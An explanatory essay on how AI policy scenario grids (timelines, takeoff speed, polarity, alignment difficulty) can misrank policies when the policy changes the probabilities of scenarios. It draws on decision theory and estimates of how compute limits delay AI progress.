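# How AI policies change the scenarios used to judge them: timelines, takeoff speed and the number of leading projects

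## Scenario grids and the axes they use

A scenario grid is a table of possible futures. A planner picks a few uncertain features of the world, gives each a few possible values, and combines them. One cell might describe a world in which very capable AI arrives soon and is easy to control. AI policy researchers use these grids to compare proposals such as a pause in AI development, a limit on the computing power that companies may use for research, export controls on chips, or an agreement between AI companies. The usual features are the date at which AI reaches some high level of capability, the speed of progress after that date, the number of leading projects, and how hard it is to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

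### Why planners use scenarios

The alternative, picking the policy that does best in the most likely future, depends on forecasts, and AI forecasts are weak. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, collects some of the evidence ("x-risk" means existential risk, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). In a large survey of AI experts by Grace and colleagues, answers varied widely between respondents and shifted with the phrasing of the question. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, though an analysis of a different set of AI questions found that they did better. The Forecasting Research Institute had domain experts and forecasters with strong track records debate AI extinction risk for months, and the two groups did not converge.

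Newer forecasts rest on much more detailed models, but they still change quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that one member's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the group's model forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large at under 4%. A policy that suited the August forecast might be a poor fit for the November one.

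Scenario planners ask how a policy would do in several futures. Few policies do well in all of them, so planners still need forecasts to judge which futures are more likely.

### How a screen works

To screen policies, a planner chooses the grid's axes and a few values for each, scores every policy in every cell, and keeps the policies that do well in most cells. Convergence Analysis describes two standards for scoring. The planner can use threat models, which are accounts of how a catastrophe could happen, and score a policy by how many of those routes it closes off. Or the planner can use theories of victory, which are accounts of how the world could avoid a catastrophe, and score a policy by whether it helps bring about a particular good outcome.

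Most of the difficulty in making a scenario grid is in defining its axes precisely enough that two people would place the same future in the same cell. Four axes come up repeatedly.

Timelines are how long it will take AI to reach a stated level of capability, and they depend heavily on how that level is defined. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) at 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. A more concrete marker is the Automated Coder, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead define in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

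Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. One can measure it as the time between two of the AI Futures Project's milestones, the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The starting point of takeoff is a convention that varies between sources. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, starts takeoff at a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which can do all AI research without people. The months between the Automated Coder and the superhuman researcher therefore count as part of timelines in METR's scheme and as part of takeoff in the other. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used a much stricter test in its 2025 scenario set, counting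 a takeoff as discontinuous if a leading developer went from 50% automation of AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. Two grids with a "fast takeoff" column may therefore describe different things.

Polarity is whether one project or country is clearly ahead (unipolar) or several are close together (multipolar). *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, 2022) treats it as a spectrum, from a single clear leader, through a group of three to five, to tens or hundreds of developers with comparable systems. The lead is the number of months by which the front project or country is ahead of the next. The Centre for Future Generations calls a developer a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and calls the American lead over China narrow if the best American developer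 is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Polarity can differ between companies and countries. If three American companies were level with one another and all well ahead of China, the world would be multipolar by company and unipolar by country.

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, even when they are too capable for people to check their work. It has no agreed unit, and planners mostly use rough grades. The company Anthropic, for example, divided its planning into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases.

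### From nine cells to fifteen million

Convergence Analysis built a small grid by crossing Anthropic's three grades with three timelines taken from an article by the economist Korinek:

| Alignment difficulty | "Business as usual" | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
| Intermediate | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
| Pessimistic | Cell 7 | Cell 8 | Cell 9 |

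The dates in the grid's columns are outdated. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A planner drawing the grid now would want at least one much earlier date, though the layout works just as well with other dates.

Scenario grids cross axes because the axes can interact. Considered alone, AGI in 20 years may look better than AGI in five because it leaves more time to prepare. But if alignment is easy, the benefits of AGI might outweigh the risks, and cell 3 could be preferable to cell 2. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, which screens broad strategies by timelines and alignment difficulty, finds this kind of interaction, favouring cooperative development with gradually increasing regulation when alignment is easy and timelines are longer.

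A grid of nine cells is small enough to consider one cell at a time. Convergence Analysis puts the usual limit of that approach at four to six axes, depending on how many values each takes. Hua and Belfield reached the limit in the full version of their study, which asked whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops. They had four axes with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations, so they scored the law along one axis at a time. This reduced the 486 judgments to 18 but left out nearly all the interactions between axes. In the shorter article, they argue that rapid development weakens enforcement because a fine that arrives several years later may not bring back competitors who have already left the market. They also argue that authorities can detect a monopoly more easily than abuses in a crowded field.

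Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, kept the combinations and let a computer reduce them. They used 14 parameters with three or four values each, 15,116,544 combinations in all. Experts rated each value for likelihood (79 responses) and for impact (42 responses). The researchers then paired the values, removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, and ran a clustering algorithm on the 1,120 pairs that remained. They settled on four scenarios:

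- Balancing Act has slow, decentralised progress, with advanced AI more than 40 years away.
- Accelerating Change has several competing blocs and advanced AI in 20 to 40 years.
- Shadow Intelligent Networks has capability spread across many interacting systems, on the same timescale.
- Emergence has a fast takeoff inside one centralised programme within 20 years.

Each scenario fixes timelines, takeoff and polarity together, which is sensible if some values rarely occur together. But Convergence Analysis points out that the clusters can be no better than the expert opinions behind them. Those experts rated 20 to 40 years from 2022, or 2042 to 2062, as the most likely timeline.

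The Centre for Future Generations narrowed its options earlier in the process, cutting 25 parameters to nine and choosing ones that were as causally independent as possible. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, discarded combinations of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

### Axes that a policy can move

All of this work is about how the axes relate to one another, not how they relate to the policy being tested. The policy can still affect either of two axes that are causally independent of each other.

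The literature's general term for these axes is "strategic parameters". Matthijs Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, defines them as facts about the world that do much to determine what kind of problem advanced AI poses for those who govern it, and therefore which interventions are appropriate or workable. A companion review, *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts them into technical, deployment and governance parameters. On this definition, the parameters come first and the choice of policy follows from them.

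Convergence Analysis adds that some parameters are rigid, such as the relationship between general intelligence and agency, which no government can change by law. Others describe the state of policy itself, such as whether international safety standards exist. Whether a parameter is rigid can also depend on the actor. A small country's AI ministry probably cannot affect when the Automated Coder arrives, but a government with authority over the largest data centres might be able to change that date considerably.

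In economists' terms, an axis is exogenous if it does not depend on the policy being scored, and endogenous if it does. Suppose a town is deciding whether to widen a road. Rainfall is exogenous, because it affects the plan (wet years mean more spending on drainage) but widening the road does not change how much it rains. Traffic is endogenous, because a wider road attracts drivers who used to take the train or stay at home. An engineer who scores the wider road "under light traffic" may therefore be assuming traffic levels that would not last once the road was widened.

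An AI policy can change the timelines used to judge it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He later proposed, as one way to do this, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. That delay is small compared with the gap between "five years" and "20 years" in the grid above, but it would be about a third of the gap between columns for 2027 and 2028.

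Existing scenario sets differ in how they treat the effect of policy on their axes. Kilian and colleagues say policy can make a direct difference mainly through one group of parameters, which covers safety techniques, governance, and who develops advanced AI and where. They put timelines, takeoff and the spread of AI systems in another group. The Centre for Future Generations includes a policy as one of its nine axes, a binding international agreement that restricts the development of models above some threshold. It also assumes that, without such an agreement, a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China cannot occur together, so policy affects which kinds of polarity are possible under its rules. Timelines forecasts can also contain assumptions about policy. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically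 feasible. That is a reasonable thing to forecast, but a planner who uses the resulting date in a grid is assuming that there will be no pause.

Of the four axes, alignment difficulty is the closest to exogenous. A policy can change how much time and money researchers have to work on the problem, but it may not be able to change how hard the problem is.

### Compute and algorithmic progress

Policies can change the values on the other three axes because AI progress depends on inputs that companies and governments partly control. The two that matter most here are compute, which is chips and how long they run, and algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets developers get a more capable model out of the same chips.

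Forecasters often multiply the two:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If a company trains a model with four times the compute and methods three times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold. The AI Futures Project assumes that capability, measured on an index that merges many benchmarks, rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Each tenfold increase then adds the same number of points, whether it comes from more chips or better methods. This lets analysts compare a policy that removes chips with one that slows research on the same scale.

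The inputs affect one another, however. Researchers find better methods by running experiments on chips, so a cap on research compute can slow algorithmic progress as well as shrink training runs. AI systems also do a growing share of the research. In the AI Futures Project's model, automating coding lets a company implement experiments faster, and better "research taste", meaning judgment about which experiments to run and what to learn from them, makes each experiment more valuable. The improved methods produce a better model, which then helps develop the next one. This loop can speed up without extra chips only if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues estimate suggests that the loop is already running.

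Policies affect different parts of a scenario. A waiting period delays the use of the newest model in research but does not reduce the number of chips. Export controls reduce the chips available to one country, which affects both its rate of progress and its position relative to its rivals. Hua and Belfield count data as a third input and observe that regulators can measure and redistribute compute more easily than data or talent, which may help explain why so many proposals are about chips. The AI Futures Project now explicitly simulates the leading company's training run, partly to estimate what happens when a policy takes away some of the run's compute.

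A planner who scores such policies in a fixed grid assumes that none of them changes timelines, takeoff speed or polarity. Several are meant to do so, so the planner may be scoring a pause or a compute cap in a scenario that the policy would change.

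## Why a fixed grid can rank policies wrongly

A policy that scores best in every cell of a grid is guaranteed to be the best policy only if the choice of policy has no effect on which cell the world ends up in. If the choice affects whether takeoff is fast or slow, a planner has to take that effect into account, even when one policy beats the alternatives in both cases. Decision theorists have studied this condition since the 1950s.

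### Savage's framework

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) describes a decision in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the decision-maker can do. A state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is a set of features of the world that the decision-maker is uncertain about and cannot control. Each act produces an outcome in each state, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is. A scenario grid has the same structure, with policies as the acts, cells as the states and scores as the utilities.

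Savage values an act by its average utility across the states, weighted by their probabilities:

value of act a = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, U(a, s) is the utility of act a in that state, and Σ means adding over all states. In *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum uses the example of an umbrella. Taking it scores 0 in rain and −1 in dry weather, because carrying it is a nuisance. Leaving it at home scores −10 in rain and 0 in dry weather. With a 30% chance of rain, taking it is worth −0.7 and leaving it is worth −3. Both calculations use the same 30%, since carrying an umbrella does not change the weather.

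If every act faces the same probabilities, an act with higher utility than another in every state must also have higher average utility. This is the dominance principle, and it appeals to scenario planners because they can apply it without any probabilities.

Following the principle leads to bad choices when acts affect which state occurs. Suppose a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass an exam or fail it, so she should not study. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for this case. Passing is worth 1 if she studies and 5 if she does not, and failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. Not studying is better whether she passes or fails. But she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not, so the expected value of studying is 0.1 and that of not studying is −0.6.

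Savage knew about the problem and required the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. "Pass" and "fail" do not meet that requirement. In a grid used to judge a pause, "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" may not meet it either.

### Jeffrey's disarmament example

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who wrote *The Logic of Decision* (1965), wanted a theory that would work even when acts and states depend on each other. One of his examples is a country deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will do the same. Titelbaum gives these utilities:

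| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

War is worse when both sides have nuclear weapons, and peace is better without the risk of accidents. Disarming is therefore 50 points better in each column. If the chance of war is the same for both acts, the expected value of disarming is 50 points higher, whatever that chance is.

A supporter of deterrence would say that the chance of war depends on whether the country arms. If the chance is 10% when it arms and 80% when it disarms, arming is worth −10 and disarming is worth −30, so arming wins even though it is worse in both columns. With these utilities, arming comes out ahead only if it cuts the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points. Someone who favours disarmament could accept Jeffrey's method and still dispute the 80%.

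Jeffrey's change to Savage's formula is to replace the probability of each state with its probability given the act:

value of act a = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

When the acts make no difference to the probabilities, this gives the same answers as Savage's formula.

### Influence and correlation

A conditional probability such as P(s | a) measures how much evidence an act provides about a state. An act can be evidence for a state without influencing it.

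In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking did not cause cancer, and that a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers someone who believes this and is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking adds one point of value for this person, cancer subtracts ten, and the chance of cancer is 80% given smoking and 20% given not smoking. Jeffrey's formula gives −7 for smoking and −2 for not smoking, so under that formula the person should not smoke. But if the gene theory were true, not smoking would not change their chance of cancer, because they would already have the gene or not.

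Causal decision theorists conclude that what counts is the effect of the act. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, say that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. If Pₐ(s) is the probability that state s would come about if the person did a, then:

value of act a = Σ Pₐ(s) × U(a, s)

In the gene story, Pₐ(cancer) is the same for both acts, so the dominance argument for smoking is sound. If the deterrence theory is right, arming makes war less likely in the disarmament story, so the dominance argument fails there. The causal formula therefore applies Jeffrey's correction when an act affects the outcome, but not when the two are only correlated.

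Philosophers still disagree about whether the causal formula is right in general. Jeffrey later argued in *Decision* that the puzzles that separate the two formulas are not genuine decision problems, and that without them conditional probabilities are good enough. Joyce (2009) notes that the choice of formula often makes no difference in practice, because acts usually indicate outcomes only to the extent that they cause them.

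The difference can matter to an AI policy planner who estimates Pₐ from a set of cases, such as a series of war games. Suppose that half of 120 simulated futures contain early signs of a fast takeoff. Takeoff turns out to be fast in 80% of the futures with signs and 20% of those without, whatever governments do. Governments pause in 50 of the 60 futures with signs and in 10 of the 60 without. Takeoff is then fast in 70% of the futures with a pause and only 30% of those without one, although pausing had no effect on takeoff speed. The planner could discover this by looking separately at the futures with signs and those without, because within each group takeoff is fast equally often whether or not governments pause.

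### The size of the error

A fixed grid uses one set of baseline probabilities, P₀, for every policy:

fixed-grid score = Σ P₀(s) × U(a, s)

The right value uses the probabilities that would hold under the policy:

corrected score = Σ Pₐ(s) × U(a, s)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the error, which is the amount the planner has to add to the fixed-grid score to correct it:

error = Σ [Pₐ(s) − P₀(s)] × U(a, s)

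The error is zero if the policy doesn't change the probabilities, because every bracketed term is then zero. It is also zero if the policy scores the same in every cell, because it then makes no difference which cell the world ends up in.

An invented example uses a grid with two cells, slow and fast takeoff, and scores each policy by the chance that things go well. A pause scores 0.80 in a slow takeoff and 0.40 in a fast one, while no pause scores 0.70 and 0.30. The baseline chance of a fast takeoff is 40%. A fixed grid uses that chance for both policies, so the pause scores 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.64 overall, and no pause scores 0.54. The pause would lead by 0.10 at any baseline, because it scores 0.10 higher in each cell.

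Now suppose that the pause raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 70%, perhaps because chips pile up during the pause and companies can use them all at once when it ends. The pause now scores 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.52, which is less than 0.54. The error is −0.12, because the pause has moved 30 percentage points of probability into a cell where its score is 0.40 lower. With two cells, the shift that cancels a policy's advantage is that advantage divided by the difference between the policy's two scores. Here that is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25 percentage points, so the pause breaks even if it raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 65%.

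The error can also make a good policy look bad. Suppose an international agreement slows AI research but is expensive to run and enforce, so it scores 0.65 in a slow takeoff and 0.25 in a fast one. It scores lower than no pause in both cells, and its overall score on the fixed grid is 0.49. But if it cuts the chance of a fast takeoff to 10%, its corrected score is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.61.

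| Policy | Score if slow | Score if fast | Fixed-grid score | Chance of fast takeoff under the policy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 70% | 0.52 |
| No pause | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 40% | 0.54 |
| Agreement | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 10% | 0.61 |

The correction reverses the whole ranking. An ordinary screen would eliminate the agreement first, since it is the worst of the three policies in both cells. Planners who drop such policies early may never examine how they affect takeoff, even if that effect is the main reason for adopting them.

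The same example can also meet Savage's requirement of independence if its states describe how the world would respond to each act. David Lewis, another causal decision theorist, used states of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls dependency hypotheses. Suppose there is a 40% chance that takeoff would be fast with or without a pause, a 30% chance that it would be slow either way, and a 30% chance that it would be fast only with a pause. Pausing still scores 0.10 higher under the first two hypotheses, but under the third it scores 0.40 and not pausing scores 0.70. The pause is therefore no longer best in every state, and the averages are again 0.52 with the pause and 0.54 without it.

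### Choosing the baseline

The table assumes that the 40% baseline describes a world with no pause, so the fixed-grid score for "no pause" needs no correction. The AI Futures Project's no-slowdown forecasts are close to this kind of baseline, but many other forecasts average over whatever governments might do.

Suppose forecasters think a pause has a one-in-three chance of happening, and that takeoff would be fast with 60% probability with a pause and 30% without one. Their overall forecast is also 40%. A planner who puts that figure in a fixed grid gets both scores wrong. The corrected scores are 0.56 for the pause and 0.58 for no pause. The pause scores lower even though 60% is below the earlier break-even point of 65%, because the 40% forecast made the no-pause score too low.

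### Screens that avoid probabilities

Planners who do not use probabilities might instead keep the policies that do well in most cells, or that do least badly in the worst cell. The first approach has the same problem, because counting cells gives every cell equal weight under every policy, even one that makes some cells much less likely.

If the planner instead judges policies by their worst cell, shifts in probability do not change the result unless a policy rules a cell out completely. This protects the planner from errors in estimating the shifts, but it also means that making a fast takeoff less likely does not improve a policy's score unless the policy makes one impossible. In the example, the worst-cell rule ranks the pause first, with 0.40, and the agreement last, with 0.25, and would do so even if the agreement cut the chance of a fast takeoff to 1%.

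Another approach is to consider a range of probabilities instead of a single forecast. In *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026) tested how well this works when decisions affect the probabilities. They compared two versions of a method that prepares for the worst probabilities within a plausible range, one in which the range depended on the decision and one in which it did not. One test problem was setting prices and stock levels for several products when a higher price reduces demand. The other was choosing where to open facilities when a nearby facility increases demand.

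Letting the range depend on the decision improved results on new data by up to 11% on average in the pricing problem and up to 7% in the facility problem. These figures come from business benchmark problems, so we can infer little from them about the size of the error in AI policy. But they suggest that allowing for uncertainty about the probabilities does not fully make up for ignoring the decision's effect on them.

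The simpler approach is common partly because it is easier. Rahimian and Mehrotra's decision-dependent models took 2 to 25 times as long to solve on the medium and large pricing problems. The standard assumption in stochastic programming, a branch of operations research, is that decisions change the outcome in each scenario but not the scenario's probability. *Scenario Aggregation using Binary Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2017) says that models without this assumption have remained very rare because they seem cumbersome to formulate.

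### When a fixed grid is good enough

A planner can often show that the error is too small to matter without estimating it exactly. The error is at most the probability that the policy moves between cells, multiplied by the spread of its scores:

size of error ≤ probability moved × (highest score − lowest score)

The planner finds the probability moved by adding up the sizes of the changes in all the cells and halving the total, because each bit of probability is counted twice, once in the cell it leaves and once in the cell it enters. The limit holds because the scores of those two cells can't differ by more than the policy's best and worst scores do. With two cells, the error equals the limit, which for the pause is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. With more cells, the error is often smaller. For example, if a policy's scores run from 0.2 to 0.7 but it moves 20 percentage points of probability between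 two cells whose scores differ by only 0.1, the limit is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the error is 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02.

The ranking holds if the limit is smaller than the gap between the two policies on the fixed grid. If neither policy matches the baseline, both scores may be wrong, and the planner should compare the sum of the two limits with the gap.

Small actors often pass this test because they can improve their own position in every cell without affecting which cell occurs. Suppose a small country's AI ministry is deciding whether to fund an AI incident response team, and scores the options by how well the country does. The team raises the score by 0.02 in each cell. Even if the ministry's decision changed the chance of a fast takeoff by a tenth of a percentage point, with a spread of 0.40 the error would be 0.0004, a fiftieth of the benefit.

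But the same ministry might fail the test if it were deciding whether to campaign for a worldwide pause. The campaign would do almost nothing for the country within any given cell, so most of its value could come from its small effect on the chance of a pause, and through that on takeoff. A small shift is safe to ignore only when it is small compared with the policy's other effects.

A fixed grid often ranks marginal policies correctly, because small changes to what a government or company already does move little probability between columns. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day waiting period would cause a delay of about four months. If the chance that superintelligence arrives in any one year near the boundary between two columns is 10%, that delay moves about three percentage points of probability across the boundary. If the policy's scores differ by at most 0.40 between cells, ignoring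 this shift changes its overall score by at most about 0.013. A waiting period that scores 0.05 better than its alternative in every cell would therefore still rank higher. However, ten such policies adopted together could move 30 points, so a planner should also test the package as a whole.

The test covers only changes in the cells' probabilities. *Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2026) points out that decisions can also affect when people find out which scenario they are in. A pause might give researchers time to discover how hard alignment is before companies build more capable systems. It would not change the difficulty or the probabilities assigned to it, but governments could choose their next policy with better information. The planner has to include that benefit in the pause's scores.

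### Counting an effect twice

Correcting the probabilities can count the same effect twice, because the people who scored the cells may already have allowed for it. Suppose an expert worries that a pause could end in a fast takeoff, and so lowers the pause's score in the slow cell from 0.80 to 0.70. The planner then raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 70% for the same reason. The pause now scores 0.49, instead of the 0.52 it would have scored if the expert had left the slow cell at 0.80.

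The score in a cell should measure how well the policy would do if the world ended up in that cell. An expert scoring a pause in a slow-takeoff cell should therefore assume that takeoff is slow. They can still subtract points for the pause's other drawbacks, such as delays to useful medicines, because those would arise even in a slow takeoff.

Timelines make this harder because most grids have wide columns. If a policy delays AGI by four months and each column spans years, most of the probability stays in the same column, so that column's score should include the benefit of four more months of safety research. When the delay does push AGI into the next column, that column's score already includes some benefit from the later date, so an expert who also adds the four months counts them twice.

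### Same label, different world

Takeoff might be slow because a treaty limits AI research or because good research ideas are scarce. Both cases belong in the "slow takeoff" column, but a policy may not work equally well in both. If ideas are scarce, nobody can go much faster, whereas any company held back by a treaty could speed up by breaking it, and takeoff could become fast if the treaty collapsed. Governments would also have to put money and political effort into enforcing the treaty, but they would already have inspectors and a forum for negotiation, which could make other safety measures easier to adopt.

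Jeffrey discusses a simpler version of this problem. Someone may care whether they gained $1,000 by work or by theft, so a table with only "success" and "failure" leaves out something that matters to them. He solves this by splitting the "success" state in two, one for each way of getting the money.

The split can change the value of the agreement in the earlier example. Under the agreement, takeoff is slow with 90% probability. This combines a 60% chance that it would have been slow anyway and a 30% chance that it is slow only because of the agreement. Suppose the expert who gave the agreement 0.65 in a slow takeoff was picturing a naturally slow one, and would give it only 0.50 if the takeoff were slow because of the agreement. The agreement's total value then falls from 0.61 to 0.565. This is still higher than the 0.54 for no pause, but the agreement would rank below no pause if the expert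 lowered that 0.50 to less than about 0.42.

### Moving several axes at once

One policy can change timelines, takeoff speed and polarity together. If the leading American companies pause and their rivals do not, AGI may arrive later, the companies' lead will probably shrink, and takeoff may be faster when they resume. A longer pause would probably increase all three effects. A planner who adjusts only the timelines axis will leave out the effect on the lead, which may be the main disadvantage of pausing unilaterally.

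Correcting each axis separately can also give the wrong answer, because a policy's score depends on how often the bad values occur together. Suppose that under the pause there is a 50% chance of a fast takeoff and a 50% chance of a close race. The pause scores 0.10 if both happen and 0.60 otherwise. If the two are independent, they occur together 25% of the time and the pause's expected score is 0.475. But if a long pause causes both and a short pause causes neither, they occur together 50% of the time and the expected score is 0.35. Each axis has the same probabilities in both cases, so a planner who scored the policy one axis at a time could not tell the cases apart.

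## Estimating how far a policy moves the arrival date

To correct a grid's timelines axis, a planner has to estimate how many months a policy would delay or bring forward a milestone such as the Automated Coder. Before that milestone, people still do an essential part of AI research, and the delay from a limit on chips depends mostly on how strongly progress responds to compute. Researchers disagree about this enough that the estimated delay could be three months or a year.

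### How a limit on compute causes delay

A limit on compute acts directly, by making training runs smaller, and indirectly, by leaving researchers fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, about the historical rate for notable models, and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 14-fold a year, so a milestone two years away requires 14 × 14 = 196 times today's effective compute.

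If a government permanently halves the compute AI companies would otherwise have, each training run is half the size it would have been. At 14-fold annual growth, making up a factor of two takes ln 2 / ln 14 = 0.26 years, or about three months. That is the whole delay if algorithms keep improving at full speed. But if running fewer experiments also halves the speed of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency rises only 1.9-fold a year, the milestone arrives after almost three years instead of two, a delay of nearly 12 months.

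The delay is much shorter if the government lifts the limit after one year. Companies can then train full-size models again, so the direct loss disappears. They still lack the discoveries they would have made during that year, at least until they catch up. Even if algorithmic progress ran at half speed for the whole year, the missing discoveries would delay the milestone by only about three months.

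### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled both effects. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time the tasks take people. Their first equation makes the horizon Y depend on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C:

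Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how strongly discovery responds to it, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Because ideas get harder to find, algorithms can improve at a steady percentage rate only if E keeps growing, and that rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If companies also split their compute between training and experiments in stable proportions, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of total compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen a doubling time of seven months to 14.

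A one-off cut has a more limited effect. Once algorithms have had time to adjust, capability in this model depends only on how much compute companies have, so a policy that sets compute back six months also sets capability back six months. Since compute that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, the permanent halving in the example would delay capability by about six months, which is between the two earlier answers.

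The model leaves out researchers, both human and AI. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If hiring continues as before, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Leaving out AI researchers matters more, because it rules out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development without extra chips. The model therefore stops being reliable once that loop drives progress, which may happen soon.

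Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after correcting for the fact that the Llama models all trained on the same amount of text regardless of size. The line flattened slightly at the top, and they do not consider the evidence decisive. The test also covers only the direct effect. Because algorithms do not vary within a family, it cannot show whether running fewer experiments would slow algorithmic improvement.

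The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues worked out how much of the past growth in time horizons came from extra training compute and attributed the rest to algorithms. They put algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a similarly wide range for other estimates, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The top figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Matching a capability may be easier than reaching a new one, since developers can train small models on the outputs of larger ones. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses about tenfold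 a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

To estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth could delay AI progress, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth stays close to the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. Under that forecast, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow period. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening in the test might suggest, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% success rises from two years to seven.

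These dates need updating. The study's baseline has time horizons doubling every seven months, but FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that AI Futures Project forecasters were using four months in April 2026. If AI passes more of the milestones before 2028, a slowdown that starts that year will delay fewer of them. The formula is more durable, and the researchers published a web tool that converts any path of compute, including one expected under a policy, into a path of time horizons.

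### How many innovations need large experiments

The indirect effect would be small if most good ideas needed little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated how many arithmetic operations the original experiments used and how powerful the hardware was.

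A cap on total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A cap on hardware at eight Nvidia H100 chips, about one server, would also have ruled out only about half. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training whole models. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

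The catalogue probably understates how much compute the research used. It leaves out failed experiments, most of the later work that checked whether ideas still helped in larger models, and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept secret. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully. Compute requirements are also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant number of operations. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, so a cap that would have been harmless a few years ago could become a serious constraint.

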